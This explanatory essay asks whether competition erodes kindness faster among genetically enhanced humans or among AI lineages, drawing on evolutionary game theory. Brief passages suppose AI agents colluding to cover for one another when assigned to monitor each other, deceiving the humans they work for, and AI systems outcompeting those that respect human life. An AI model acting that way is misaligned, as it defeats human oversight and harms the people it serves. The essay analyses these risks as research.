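# Does Competition Erode Benevolent Values Faster Among Enhanced Humans or Among AI Systems?

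## The two processes and the question

Human genetic enhancement and artificial intelligence could each produce agents far more capable than anyone alive today. In the enhancement case, parents use genetic technology to have more capable children, who grow up and use better technology for their own children, so capability rises over several human generations. In the AI case, developers release models. Firms, states and users keep the models that serve them and drop the others, and developers build the next models from those that remain. People and organisations compete throughout both processes, and ruthless agents may do better than kind ones. Whether competition erodes kindness more reliably among enhanced people or among AI systems is an open question, and part of the disagreement is about what words such as "selection" mean.

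Advocates call the genetic technology reprogenetics. *New cause area*, a post on an effective altruism forum, defines it as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. In the mildest version, parents choose among a handful of embryos from one round of IVF. Iterated embryo selection, which is still only a proposal, would run several generations of selection in the laboratory before any child is born. Gene editing would change chosen stretches of DNA directly.

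For AI, the unit to follow is the AI lineage, a series of models in which each inherits weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data, methods or design from earlier ones. A lineage can grow when a developer builds a successor or when someone runs more copies of an existing model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Enhanced people can't be copied this way, because even a clone would take years to grow up.

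### Benevolent values and three ways of losing them

Benevolent values are dispositions to give weight to the welfare of others for its own sake, even when this requires some sacrifice. A ruthless disposition is a readiness to harm, deceive or exploit others whenever doing so is advantageous. Someone who never cheats and never gives anything away has neither disposition.

The words "for its own sake" exclude decent behaviour that depends on a reward. A shopkeeper who is honest only because customers come back will overcharge a tourist. Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper presents a mathematical model of AI systems with a similar incentive. An "aligned" AI instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" instance spends everything on replicating itself. Aligned instances can still prosper if, after a shared failure such as an outage, humans selectively restore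 the systems that helped them. They lose this advantage if humans stop being selective or the systems learn to restore themselves. The model therefore tracks helpful conduct that is rewarded, whereas a benevolent agent would keep helping after the rewards stopped, at least until its rivals crowded it out.

The two can look identical from outside for a long time, so most of the theory is about behaviour. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), for example, defines an AI as selfish if it propagates itself at others' expense, whether or not it has any selfish intent. Defining benevolence as a disposition is a little more demanding, because a disposition includes what an agent would do when nobody is checking. This definition does not require deciding whether a language model feels anything.

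Value drift is any change in the values of a population or lineage over time, whatever its cause. The change can be for the better. Harmful drift can result from selection, transmission change, or the corruption of individuals who gain power.

Selection changes a population when individuals with some traits leave more copies, descendants or influence than others. The individuals themselves don't have to change. If customers prefer a model that flatters them to a candid one, and the developer retires the candid one, the population of models becomes less honest even though neither model changed.

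Transmission change occurs when a trait changes as it is passed on, through upbringing, editing or retraining, rather than through differential success. Kind parents may raise a callous child. A clinic may edit a DNA variant without knowing that it also affects temperament. A developer may make a truthful model less truthful by retraining it to sell insurance. Competition may still contribute indirectly, for example by pushing the developer to rush.

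Corruption by power happens within one person's life, when someone with good values acquires wealth, office or unusual abilities and their values then get worse. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification and favours it, discusses this danger alongside another that people easily confuse with it. If only a few people have an empowering technology, a minority that already deviates from common morality might capture it, or the minority with access might start to deviate. Capture is a form of selection, because people who were already ruthless end up with more influence. Those who start to deviate after getting access were decent beforehand, so screening them at that point would not have revealed a problem.

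It is less clear what corruption would mean for an AI model. A model's conduct may worsen as its owner gives it wider permissions, even while its weights stay fixed, but in that case the bad disposition was arguably there from the beginning and had no opportunity to show. If the developer then trains a successor on records of that conduct, the damage passes to later models as transmission change.

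### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions are usually called variation, differential success and inheritance, and none of them requires DNA.

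Among enhanced people, variation comes from differing genomes, upbringings and parental choices. Traits are inherited through genes and through what parents and schools teach. Success means having more children, or more wealth and positions of authority, than others. Among AI systems, variation comes from different training runs and designs. Traits are inherited through copied weights, reused data and methods, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Success means winning more users, money and computing power. Different parties can control different parts of this process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in which present AIs design their descendants while humans decide which of them get resources.

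An equation by George Price keeps selection and transmission apart. Let z be 1 for a benevolent agent and 0 for any other, and let w be the number of successors an agent leaves. Write W for the average of w, and ΔZ for the change in the benevolent share from one generation to the next. Then

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is negative when benevolent agents leave fewer successors than the rest. The other term is the average difference between agents and their own successors, weighted by how many successors each agent has. Upbringing, editing and retraining affect this term.

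If 50 benevolent agents leave an average of 0.9 successors each, 50 ruthless agents leave an average of 1.1, and all successors copy their predecessors, the next generation will have 45 benevolent agents and 55 ruthless ones. Selection would therefore lower the benevolent share by five percentage points. But if schooling turns one in eleven of the ruthless agents' successors benevolent, five of the 55 change and the population returns to 50 and 50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the philosopher Samir Okasha treats such a case, in which a bias in transmission exactly offsets selection, as one where natural selection is going on although the population does not evolve.

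So a steady share of kind people, or of honest models, is poor evidence that competition is harmless. Teachers or safety engineers may be repairing in every generation what competition takes away, and the share would then fall if they lost their funding. A falling share is equally poor evidence that competition is harmful, because clumsy retraining could cause the same fall in a lineage with no rivals. The equation has no separate term for corruption. It counts a corrupted agent's worse values as transmission change if the agent passes them on, and otherwise misses them, even though they affect the people living under that agent.

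Transmission can also change a population faster than selection does. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adjust after its environment changes. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, choosing the first with an inherited probability f. In each generation the same action succeeds for everyone, and members who took the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when f equals p, because a lineage that always took the same action would eventually die out. Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, no lineage can alter its f, so when p changes, the population adapts only as lineages whose f is closer to the new p outgrow the others. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, members learn and pass on what they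 learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the agent-directed process is the fastest and the Darwinian process the slowest.

Then Lo and Zhao give the agents a faulty test. The lineage now moves toward the wrong target, and more search gets it there sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. This reverses the usual worry, because transmission causes the damage and selection can repair it. The model includes only one behaviour and doesn't represent anyone's welfare, so it cannot show whether kindness survives. It does show that competition is only one possible explanation when a lineage goes wrong. Parents who choose their children's genes also steer transmission, using tests that may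 be wrong.

### Children and influence

Biological success is measured in offspring, but people with more children don't necessarily have more power in society. A ruthless magnate without children can set the terms on which millions of people live. Among enhanced people, benevolent families could grow in number while ruthless individuals take the top posts.

AI systems have no births, so selection among them works almost entirely through influence, meaning how many copies run, how much computing power they get, and how many decisions people leave to them. Hendrycks argues that evolution needs only some resemblance between one version and the next, and gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread so well that rivals began imitating it. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich also accept that things can evolve without clear acts of reproduction, and mention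 empires and human societies, which simply grow at different rates. But they class these as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution and doubt that conclusions from the central cases apply to them.

Counting successors also ignores generation time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring but one reproduces twice as fast, and the population still evolves. A comparison between people and AI models therefore has to account for generation time. It also has to use the same measure of success for both, so it can't set birth rates among enhanced families against market shares among chatbots. Influence is the measure that both processes share. Selection among humans is also faster by this measure, because promotions, elections and bankruptcies shift influence among living adults within a single generation.

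### What "more reliably" could mean

One process might erode benevolent values more reliably than another by being faster, removing more of them per calendar year. It might be stronger, with more lost in each generation, so parents or developers have to do more to make up the loss. It might operate under most laws, markets and cultures rather than only a few bad ones. Or its effects might be harder to reverse.

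Whether values erode more among AI systems or enhanced humans can depend on whether we compare speed, strength, breadth or permanence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the benevolent share of AI systems falls by two percentage points with each model generation, with four generations a year, while the benevolent share of enhanced people falls by ten points per 25-year generation. The AI decline is then twenty times as fast per year (eight points against 0.4), but the human decline is five times as strong per generation. Suppose also that the AI decline occurs wherever such systems compete, while the human decline occurs only in countries where enhancement is a privilege of the rich. The AI decline is then broader. But if developers have kept the old weights and can restore an earlier model within a month, while families would need at least another generation to undo their loss, the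 human decline is more lasting. Other assumptions would change the result. For example, the old weights would be of little use if the AI systems ran on machines that no developer controlled.

Published studies do not always measure speed in the sense a reader has in mind. Lo and Zhao measure adaptation time in generations, so converting their ranking to calendar time requires knowing how long a generation lasts in each process. Claims about reversal should also distinguish restoring good values from keeping them. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, humans can establish alignment by restricting which systems may be deployed, but it erodes after they lift the restrictions unless something else still rewards it.

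### Where the question comes from

Samuel Butler was writing about the evolution of machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The modern question emerged in the 2000s, when futurists began to apply evolutionary theory to humanity's long-term prospects. In a 2004 paper, Nick Bostrom asked whether unguided evolution might eliminate much of what people value. Hendrycks applied the Darwinian argument to present-day AI development in 2023. Writers on AI risk had long compared human enhancement with AI, but a new dispute began in November 2025, when the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that enhanced humans would pose a deeper alignment problem than AI. He meant that it would be harder to ensure they had good values. Hänni replied in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* that humanity should keep improving human capabilities for at least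 the next hundred years instead of creating AIs smarter than humans.

The argument over Darwinian AI has continued separately. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels side broadly with Hendrycks. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Boudry argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest, and made the same case in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published their paper. The three maintained in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Both sides accept that AI systems evolving outside human control would be dangerous, but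 they disagree about how close that is and how much a breeder's good intentions reduce the risk. Their exchange hardly mentions enhanced humans, and Hänni's list of considerations has little to do with selection, so the people who know most about each half of the comparison have mostly not been arguing with each other.

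## When competition rewards kindness and when it punishes it

Biologists and economists have studied for decades how helpful agents fare against selfish ones. Their simplest tool is the donation game, in which one person can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. Both are measured in fitness, the expected number of successors. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) covers both genetic and cultural reproduction, so a successor may be a child or someone who picks up the behaviour.

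Suppose that 90% of a large population are helpers, and that everyone has a baseline fitness of 10 and meets one partner at random. Helping raises the partner's fitness by b = 3 and lowers the helper's by c = 1. Everyone can expect to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from their partner, so helpers end up with 11.7 on average and non-helpers with 12.7. The population average is 11.8. If successors behave as their predecessors did, helpers will make up 0.9 × 11.7 / 11.8 of the next generation, or about 89.2%.

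Average fitness also falls, from 11.8 to about 11.785, because each helper adds 2 to the total and there are now fewer helpers. Non-helpers' fitness is exactly 1 higher than helpers' whatever the mix, so the decline continues. Helpers fall to half the population after about 26 generations and eventually disappear, leaving an average fitness of 10, compared with 12 in a population of only helpers.

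Helpers decline more slowly when the game matters less relative to everything else in life. With a baseline of 100 instead of 10, the same game would lower the helpers' share by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the first generation, so kindness can be a real disadvantage and still take a very long time to disappear.

### Selection and transmission in the example

A slightly different form of the Price equation shows where the helpers' loss comes from. With z now equal to 1 for a helper and 0 for anyone else, it is

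W × ΔZ = β × Var(z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term is still selection and the second is still transmission change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the covariance in the earlier form equals the slope β of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. Here β is −1, the fitness gap between helpers and the rest, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The transmission term is zero because successors copy their predecessors. The helpers' share therefore falls by 0.09 / 11.8, or about 0.76 percentage points.

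This form also shows that selection stops when helping brings no net advantage or disadvantage, so β is zero, or when everyone is equally helpful, so the variance is zero.

Critics including Nowak and the economist Matthijs van Veelen have called the Price equation a tautology. Van Veelen compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you must always score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. The biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds that in its most abstract form it lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. A forecast also requires the costs, the benefits and the pattern of meetings.

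### Helpers who meet helpers

The pattern of meetings can reverse the result. Suppose that with probability r a person's partner is certain to be of the same type, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. This r measures assortment, the degree to which agents with a trait meet others who share it more often than chance would have it. If p is the helpers' share, a helper meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r. Helpers therefore receive rb more than non-helpers and pay c more, and they spread when

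rb > c

With b at 3 and c at 1, r must exceed one third for helping to spread. At an r of 0.5, helpers in the example would have a fitness of 11.85 and non-helpers 11.35, and the helpers' share would rise from 90% to about 90.4%. Average fitness would still start at 11.8, because assortment only redirects existing help toward helpers.

The condition is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain sacrifice among relatives. Relatives share genes by descent, so r is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. But the derivation above does not depend on kinship. According to *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, which cites a review by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, the familiar explanations of altruism all rely on like individuals interacting with each other. Copies of one AI model that work only with each other would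 have an r close to 1, so a tendency to help fellow copies could spread whenever b exceeded c even slightly.

The simple rule assumes that each act of help has a fixed effect that adds to the others, but often it doesn't, as when a second rescuer contributes little after the first has arrived. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to fit a straight line to data on reproductive success and use its slopes as b and c. The rule then holds for any population over one generation, but only because the researcher already knows whether the trait increased. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) derives a family of rules with extra terms for effects that are nonlinear or depend on each other. The simple rule is still useful for working out whether a change favors kindness, but much less useful for predicting how much kindness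 will increase or decline in an actual society.

### Repeated dealings, reputation and punishment

If two people are likely to meet again, each can make future help depend on what the other did last time. Suppose helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, and let v be the probability of another round after each one. A player using the strategy called tit for tat helps first and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players each gain b − c per round, over an average of 1 / (1 − v) rounds. Someone who never helps gains b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat does better if (b − c) / (1 − v) > b, or v > c/b.

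Tit for tat won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but one accidental refusal sets off a long series of retaliations. Nowak explains that a more generous version forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three in the example.

Reputation can have the same effect among people who will never meet again. Suppose helpers refuse anyone they know to be selfish, and know a stranger's record with probability q. In a population of such helpers, a selfish person receives (1 − q)b on average, because only those who don't know their record will help, while a helper ends up with b − c. Helpers do better if q > c/b. But reliable records are a demanding requirement. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, analysed all possible moral rules for a setting where people judge each other privately.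 Many rules were evolutionarily stable when nobody made errors, but none were once errors occurred.

People can also compete to be chosen as partners. *Runaway Competition* describes a biological market in which help is scarce and individuals raise their value to others by being helpful. Such a market favors helping when the resulting increase in the chance of getting a helpful partner, multiplied by the benefit of that partner's help (b), exceeds what the helper gives up (c). This is Hamilton's rule with partner choice as the source of assortment. The market does not protect someone who has no alternative partners.

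Punishment can sustain helping even when the helper gains nothing from it. If helping means giving up c, and someone who refuses is caught with probability d and then loses f, helping is the better option when df > c. But punishers usually have to give something up too, so people may leave punishing to others. A group can also use punishment to enforce a cruel rule as easily as a kind one.

Nowak gives conditions for two further cases. When people interact only with their neighbours on a network, clusters of helpers can survive competition from non-helpers. When a population is divided into groups of limited size, non-helpers grow faster than helpers within every mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split more often than groups of non-helpers. The group condition is an approximation that assumes weak selection and groups that rarely split.

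| Mechanism | Helping can succeed if | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment | rb > c | r is above 1/3 |
| Repeated dealings | vb > c | another round has a chance above 1/3 |
| Reputation | qb > c | people know more than 1/3 of records |
| Networks | b/c > k | people have fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is less than twice m |
| Punishment | df > c | the penalty is above 2 if half are caught |

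These mechanisms reward helpful behavior, so a ruthless agent with good foresight would behave helpfully under several of them, like a shopkeeper who is honest only with regular customers.

### From conduct to preferences

Economists study whether kind motives survive by modelling evolution as acting on preferences instead of actions. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Agents inherit preferences and choose whatever they prefer. Their choices determine their material success, which determines which preferences spread. An agent can sincerely want something that doesn't maximise its own material success.

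Agents who want only their own success do not always win when others can see what they want. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example of two people fishing in the same lake. A person who makes effort x while the other makes effort y has fitness (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's effort reduces the other's return. Two people who maximise their own fitness both choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose a few spiteful people join the population, each maximising their own fitness minus half of the other person's. When a spiteful fisher meets an ordinary one, the spiteful fisher raises effort to about 4.52, and the ordinary one, who can see the spite, cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that ordinary people get from each other, so spite can invade.

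If we change one sign so that each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, kindness becomes an advantage. Fitness is now (10 + y/2)x − x², and two self-interested partners get 44.44 each. A rare altruist, who adds half of the partner's fitness to his or her own, works harder, and the partner responds by working harder too. The altruist gets 44.47 and the partner gets 47.56, so the altruist does worse than the partner but better than self-interested people who are paired with each other. Two altruists get 48 each, which is more than a self-interested person gets with an altruist, so altruists keep their advantage as they become common. The same visible concern for another person's welfare can thus be an advantage in shared production and a handicap in a contest over a fixed resource.

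Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied in 2007 what survives when any preference may appear and people meet at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarises their finding that only efficient outcomes can survive if preferences are perfectly visible, while self-interested behaviour is robust if preferences are completely hidden. The first part is compatible with the success of spite in the lake, because newcomers would outdo a spiteful population if they recognised each other, fished moderately together and otherwise acted as the residents did. Two spiteful fishers get only about 14.8 each, whereas two people who both held their effort to about 3.3 would get 16.7.

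If nobody can tell that someone has a conscience, nobody can treat them differently because of it, and they only forgo gains that others take. *Recent Developments in Evolution* therefore describes the assumption that players observe each other's preferences as the main difficulty with the indirect approach.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, a working paper that they published in 2013, keep preferences hidden but drop the assumption that people meet at random. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to someone who does x when the other person does y. Their agents maximise

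(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff if both people acted the same way, an idea from Kant's ethics. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. Alger and Weibull prove, under some technical conditions, that the evolutionarily stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment. If people meet at random, assortment is zero and pure self-interest is stable. With any positive assortment, pure self-interest is unstable whenever one person's payoff depends on what the other does.

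In the donation game, helping changes the self-interested part by −(1 − κ)c and the moral part by κ(b − c). The total is κb − c, so a person with degree of morality κ helps when κb > c. This is Hamilton's rule again, with κ in place of r. Weak assortment would therefore not eliminate kindness altogether. An agent with a κ of 0.2 would refuse to help in the example, where the benefit is three times the cost, but would help if the benefit were more than five times the cost. We should expect competition to first eliminate help whose cost is high relative to its benefit.

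Kantian concern differs somewhat from benevolence, because asking what would happen if everyone did likewise doesn't require caring about anyone in particular. An altruist who gave the other person's payoff a weight of κ would make the same choices as a Kantian in the donation game, but the two can choose differently in other games.

Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. They find that purely selfish agents can lose because they get stuck in inefficient dealings with each other. Agents who maximise the joint payoff can also lose, because others exploit their willingness to accept a bad share. When preferences are visible, two kinds do well in every game of the type Wang and Wu study. Morally constrained selfish agents insist on an efficient arrangement first and then seek the largest share for themselves. Parochial efficient agents value only dealings with their own type, where they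 maximise the joint payoff.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial agents keep their advantage. A morally constrained selfish agent who leaves a bad partner may end up with an impostor who behaves badly, so leaving may not be worth the risk. Parochial agents get nothing they value from a partner of another type anyway, so the risk of meeting impostors doesn't deter them from looking for each other. This is bad news for general benevolence, because the agents who cooperate generously in the model have no concern for anyone outside their own type.

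### Visible sincerity and readable programs

Since hidden kindness does poorly when agents meet at random, much depends on whether kind agents can prove they are kind. The economist Robert Frank gave the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in dealings that depend on trust. Some valuable agreements require people to do something later, when they will have a reason not to. Someone whose conscience visibly prevents cheating can enter such agreements, while a purely calculating person can't.

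The argument works only if the signal is hard to fake. Suppose that helpers in the donation game help only those who seem sincere, and that 90% of helpers and 30% of non-helpers seem sincere. With helpers at 90% of the population, b at 3 and c at 1, helpers have a fitness of 11.59 and non-helpers 10.81. If non-helpers learn to seem sincere 60% of the time, they overtake helpers, 11.62 to 11.56. Helpers must also be common enough to meet one another. If only one person in ten were a helper, helpers would lose even at the original 30% rate, because they would waste too much help on impostors and rarely meet anyone who returned it.

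Computer programs could in principle offer better proof of trustworthiness than a human blush, because other programs can read their code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a simple example for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does. The example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching programs because the other would then defect. But this arrangement is fragile,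 because adding a single comment to one copy makes the other defect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program, DupocBot, which defects unless it can find a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of it cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. The reason is related to Löb's theorem in logic, which states that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both copies cooperate would make both cooperate, so the premise holds, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists.

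*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) extends the idea to human institutions, since a company can read another company's bylaws. The results are often hard to guess. Some designs cooperate when one would expect them to defect against each other, and some defect when one would expect them to cooperate. When players can inspect each other, a conditional promise is credible even if they meet only once. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts from the same premise in its tests of language models.

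Full access to another agent's workings is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also model players who get only partial information about each other's programs. In their calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread at the expense of less successful ones. They do not treat this as good news, because AI agents that people have assigned to check on each other could cooperate by covering for one another.

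Program equilibrium doesn't require kindness, since a selfish designer would have good reason to submit DupocBot. Players verify what the other will do instead of trusting the other's character, and the verification covers only that game.

### Why a few exploiters can persist

In the donation game with random meetings, selfishness has the same advantage whether it is rare or common. In other situations, exploitation is most successful when few people practise it, which biologists call frequency dependence. In the fishing example, spiteful people do better than the others by about 0.025 when they are rare, because almost everyone they meet gives way. When nearly everyone is spiteful, a self-interested person gets 14.98 and a spiteful person gets 14.81, because spiteful people damage each other. If those were the only two types, the population would settle at about 13% spiteful people. If spite's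 disadvantage when common were half as large, the share would be about 23%.

In *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) applied this reasoning to people who repeatedly and coldly harm and manipulate others. Mealey argued that a society of mostly trusting people has room for a small number of cheats, but if cheats became common, people would grow wary and cheats would gain less. In this account, genetic predisposition to sociopathy varies across the population, and selection keeps a small, fixed percentage of people as cheats. Social and developmental circumstances affect who else cheats, so Mealey distinguished two developmental routes to sociopathy that might call for different remedies.

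The theory fits the fact that such people persist as a minority, but this is weak evidence for it. A 2004 commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well. Recurring harmful mutations, for instance, can keep a trait at a low level even if it never benefits its bearers. A later review, *Is it good to be bad*, proposes that environment, development and culture can affect whether psychopathic traits help or hurt their bearers, so there may be no single figure for their success.

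Competition can also help altruists when it sets defectors against each other. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) argue in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* that such environments allow strong altruism to evolve even when relatives hardly ever interact. In their view, competition affects defectors as well as altruists, and may affect defectors more.

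A stable minority of exploiters is only reassuring if power is spread evenly. Suppose 3% of people are ruthless and each is four times as likely as anyone else to reach a senior post. They would hold 11% of senior posts while remaining 3% of the population. Frequency dependence would limit their influence as well as their numbers only if ruthless leaders obstructed each other or provoked resistance as they gained power.

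### What to check in a given population

According to the theory, competition can favour kindness or ruthlessness, depending on who deals with whom, what they can learn about each other, whether they will meet again, who can punish, and how much the weaker party can offer or threaten. We have to find out these conditions for enhanced people or AI systems before applying the theory to them.

Assortment favors kindness only when people are sorted by kindness itself. Enhanced people might marry, study and work mostly with each other, but this would not help the kind ones unless they also found each other. If enhancement sorted people only by ability, a benevolent person could face as many ruthless partners as before, and both sides would be better at deception. Copies of the same AI model have exactly the same dispositions, while models from rival developers may have little in common.

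Observability depends on how well agents can detect kindness and how well they can fake it. If both abilities improve together, more capable agents may be no easier to read than less capable ones. The relevant number is the gap between the share of kind agents who pass as kind and the share of unkind agents who do. In the earlier example, the helpers lost their lead when this gap shrank from 60 to 30 percentage points.

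Whether repeated dealings reward kindness depends on which party remembers them. An AI instance may exist for a single task and never meet its partner again, but the company behind it may deal with the same customers for years. The company then has a reason to make its systems reliable, even if an instance would gain by cheating. Enhanced people have long lives and lasting reputations, which favours reciprocity, although someone about to retire or emigrate has less to lose.

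Punishment fails if the offender can't be caught or can absorb the penalty. A fine that would ruin a shopkeeper would barely affect a rich firm, so f in the condition df > c should measure how much the penalty hurts the offender. Punishment also needs someone strong enough to carry it out and willing to bear the losses that punishing brings.

Relative power affects all the other conditions. Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires both individuals to be able to help. Suppose a strong agent loses 1 unit by helping a weak one, and the most it can get back is 0.5. It then loses 0.5 in every round of mutual help, and meeting more often can't make up for that. If the weak agent can't punish either, a self-interested strong agent has no reason to help. Reputation might still give it one, but only if other strong agents care how their peers treat the weak.

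A population can meet every condition for cooperation among its own members and still treat weaker outsiders badly. Enhanced people could be honest and generous with each other while neglecting everyone else. AI agents could cooperate with each other reliably, and even better than humans do, while deceiving the humans they work for. Similarly, helpers in Nowak's model of competing groups help only members of their own group.

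How agents treat outsiders depends on how broadly the preferences that survive competition apply. Alger and Weibull's moral agents give the same weight to morality whoever they meet, because their preferences don't depend on the other person's type. If they gained power over outsiders, they might keep treating them decently even though nothing rewarded it any longer. Wang and Wu's parochial agents would not, because they never valued dealings with outsiders. Either kind of agent can cooperate at a high level within its own population, so an outsider can't infer from that cooperation which kind they are facing.

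## Whether good values carry a cost that competition must punish

Hamilton's rule and the related conditions show when selection favors helping other agents. An older worry is about how agents use their own resources. Anyone who spends time or money on music, rest or relieving suffering has less left for growth than a rival who spends everything on growth. If the rival's lead compounds, much of what people value could disappear, even if everyone keeps their promises.

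### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two futures in which agents who spend everything on surviving and multiplying outcompete agents who spend part of their resources on what they value for its own sake.

In one scenario, minds hand over their thinking piece by piece to outside programs that do each task better. The programs aren't conscious, so the result is a productive economy in which nobody experiences anything. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists people's present inability to become such "mindless outsourcers" among the limits that technology might remove. Sotala also compares AI systems to Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman copied viral RNA in test tubes for many rounds, and ever shorter strands took over because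 those that had lost unneeded genes copied faster. In the same way, AI systems that don't have to respect human life and property might outcompete those that do.

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. He returned to both scenarios in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, describes how the work-only scenario might happen to brain emulations, which are human minds copied into software. Employers could copy the most willing workers and switch the copies off when a job ended. It is unclear whether such workers would be miserable, since happiness might help them work.

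The two scenarios matter for benevolence because caring for others also uses up resources. Feeding strangers, like collecting paintings, leaves less for growth. Neither scenario is about cruelty, since a mind that never rests could still be fond of its colleagues.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length, thinks people reject such futures too quickly. Foragers despised how farmers lived, and farmers despised the ways of industrial society, so Hanson advises studying our descendants' lives in detail before disowning them. This advice is reasonable for leisure and taste but helps less with benevolence, because our descendants could be proud of their lives and content with them while caring about nobody else.

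### What the argument requires

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and reinvest what they earn. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The other spends a tenth of its returns on things it values and grows by 4.5%. After about 145 years, the second group's share of their combined wealth will have fallen from a half to a third. If reinvested wealth doubled every year instead, spending a tenth of returns would cause the same loss in about thirteen and a half years. So the argument is more pressing for software that can copy itself than for people, who need decades to raise a child.

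The calculation assumes that the spending brings no return, but spending on others often earns loyal employees or a good reputation. Bostrom answers that evolution doesn't guarantee progress, and that good things that evolved because they were useful may not survive once circumstances change.

It also assumes that each group passes on its habits intact. This is doubtful among people, whose heirs may be more or less generous than they were. A ruthless founder's heirs, for example, may give the fortune away. But if an AI system copied itself exactly, a habit of spending nothing on others could persist for as long as the copying continued.

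Finally, somebody has to care only about growth. Few people do, however ambitious, and genetic enhancement wouldn't by itself create such people. Nobody has to build an AI system with that goal either, but a developer could build one by accident or out of curiosity, and it could then be copied many times.

### Why Bostrom turned to a singleton

An individual can't solve this problem by behaving well, because they would fall behind. A state could solve it within its borders by taking a tenth of everyone's returns and spending the money on rest, art and the relief of suffering. The spenders could then stop paying for these things themselves, and both groups would grow by 4.5%. But a neighbouring state without the tax would grow by 5%, so the same competition would resume between states.

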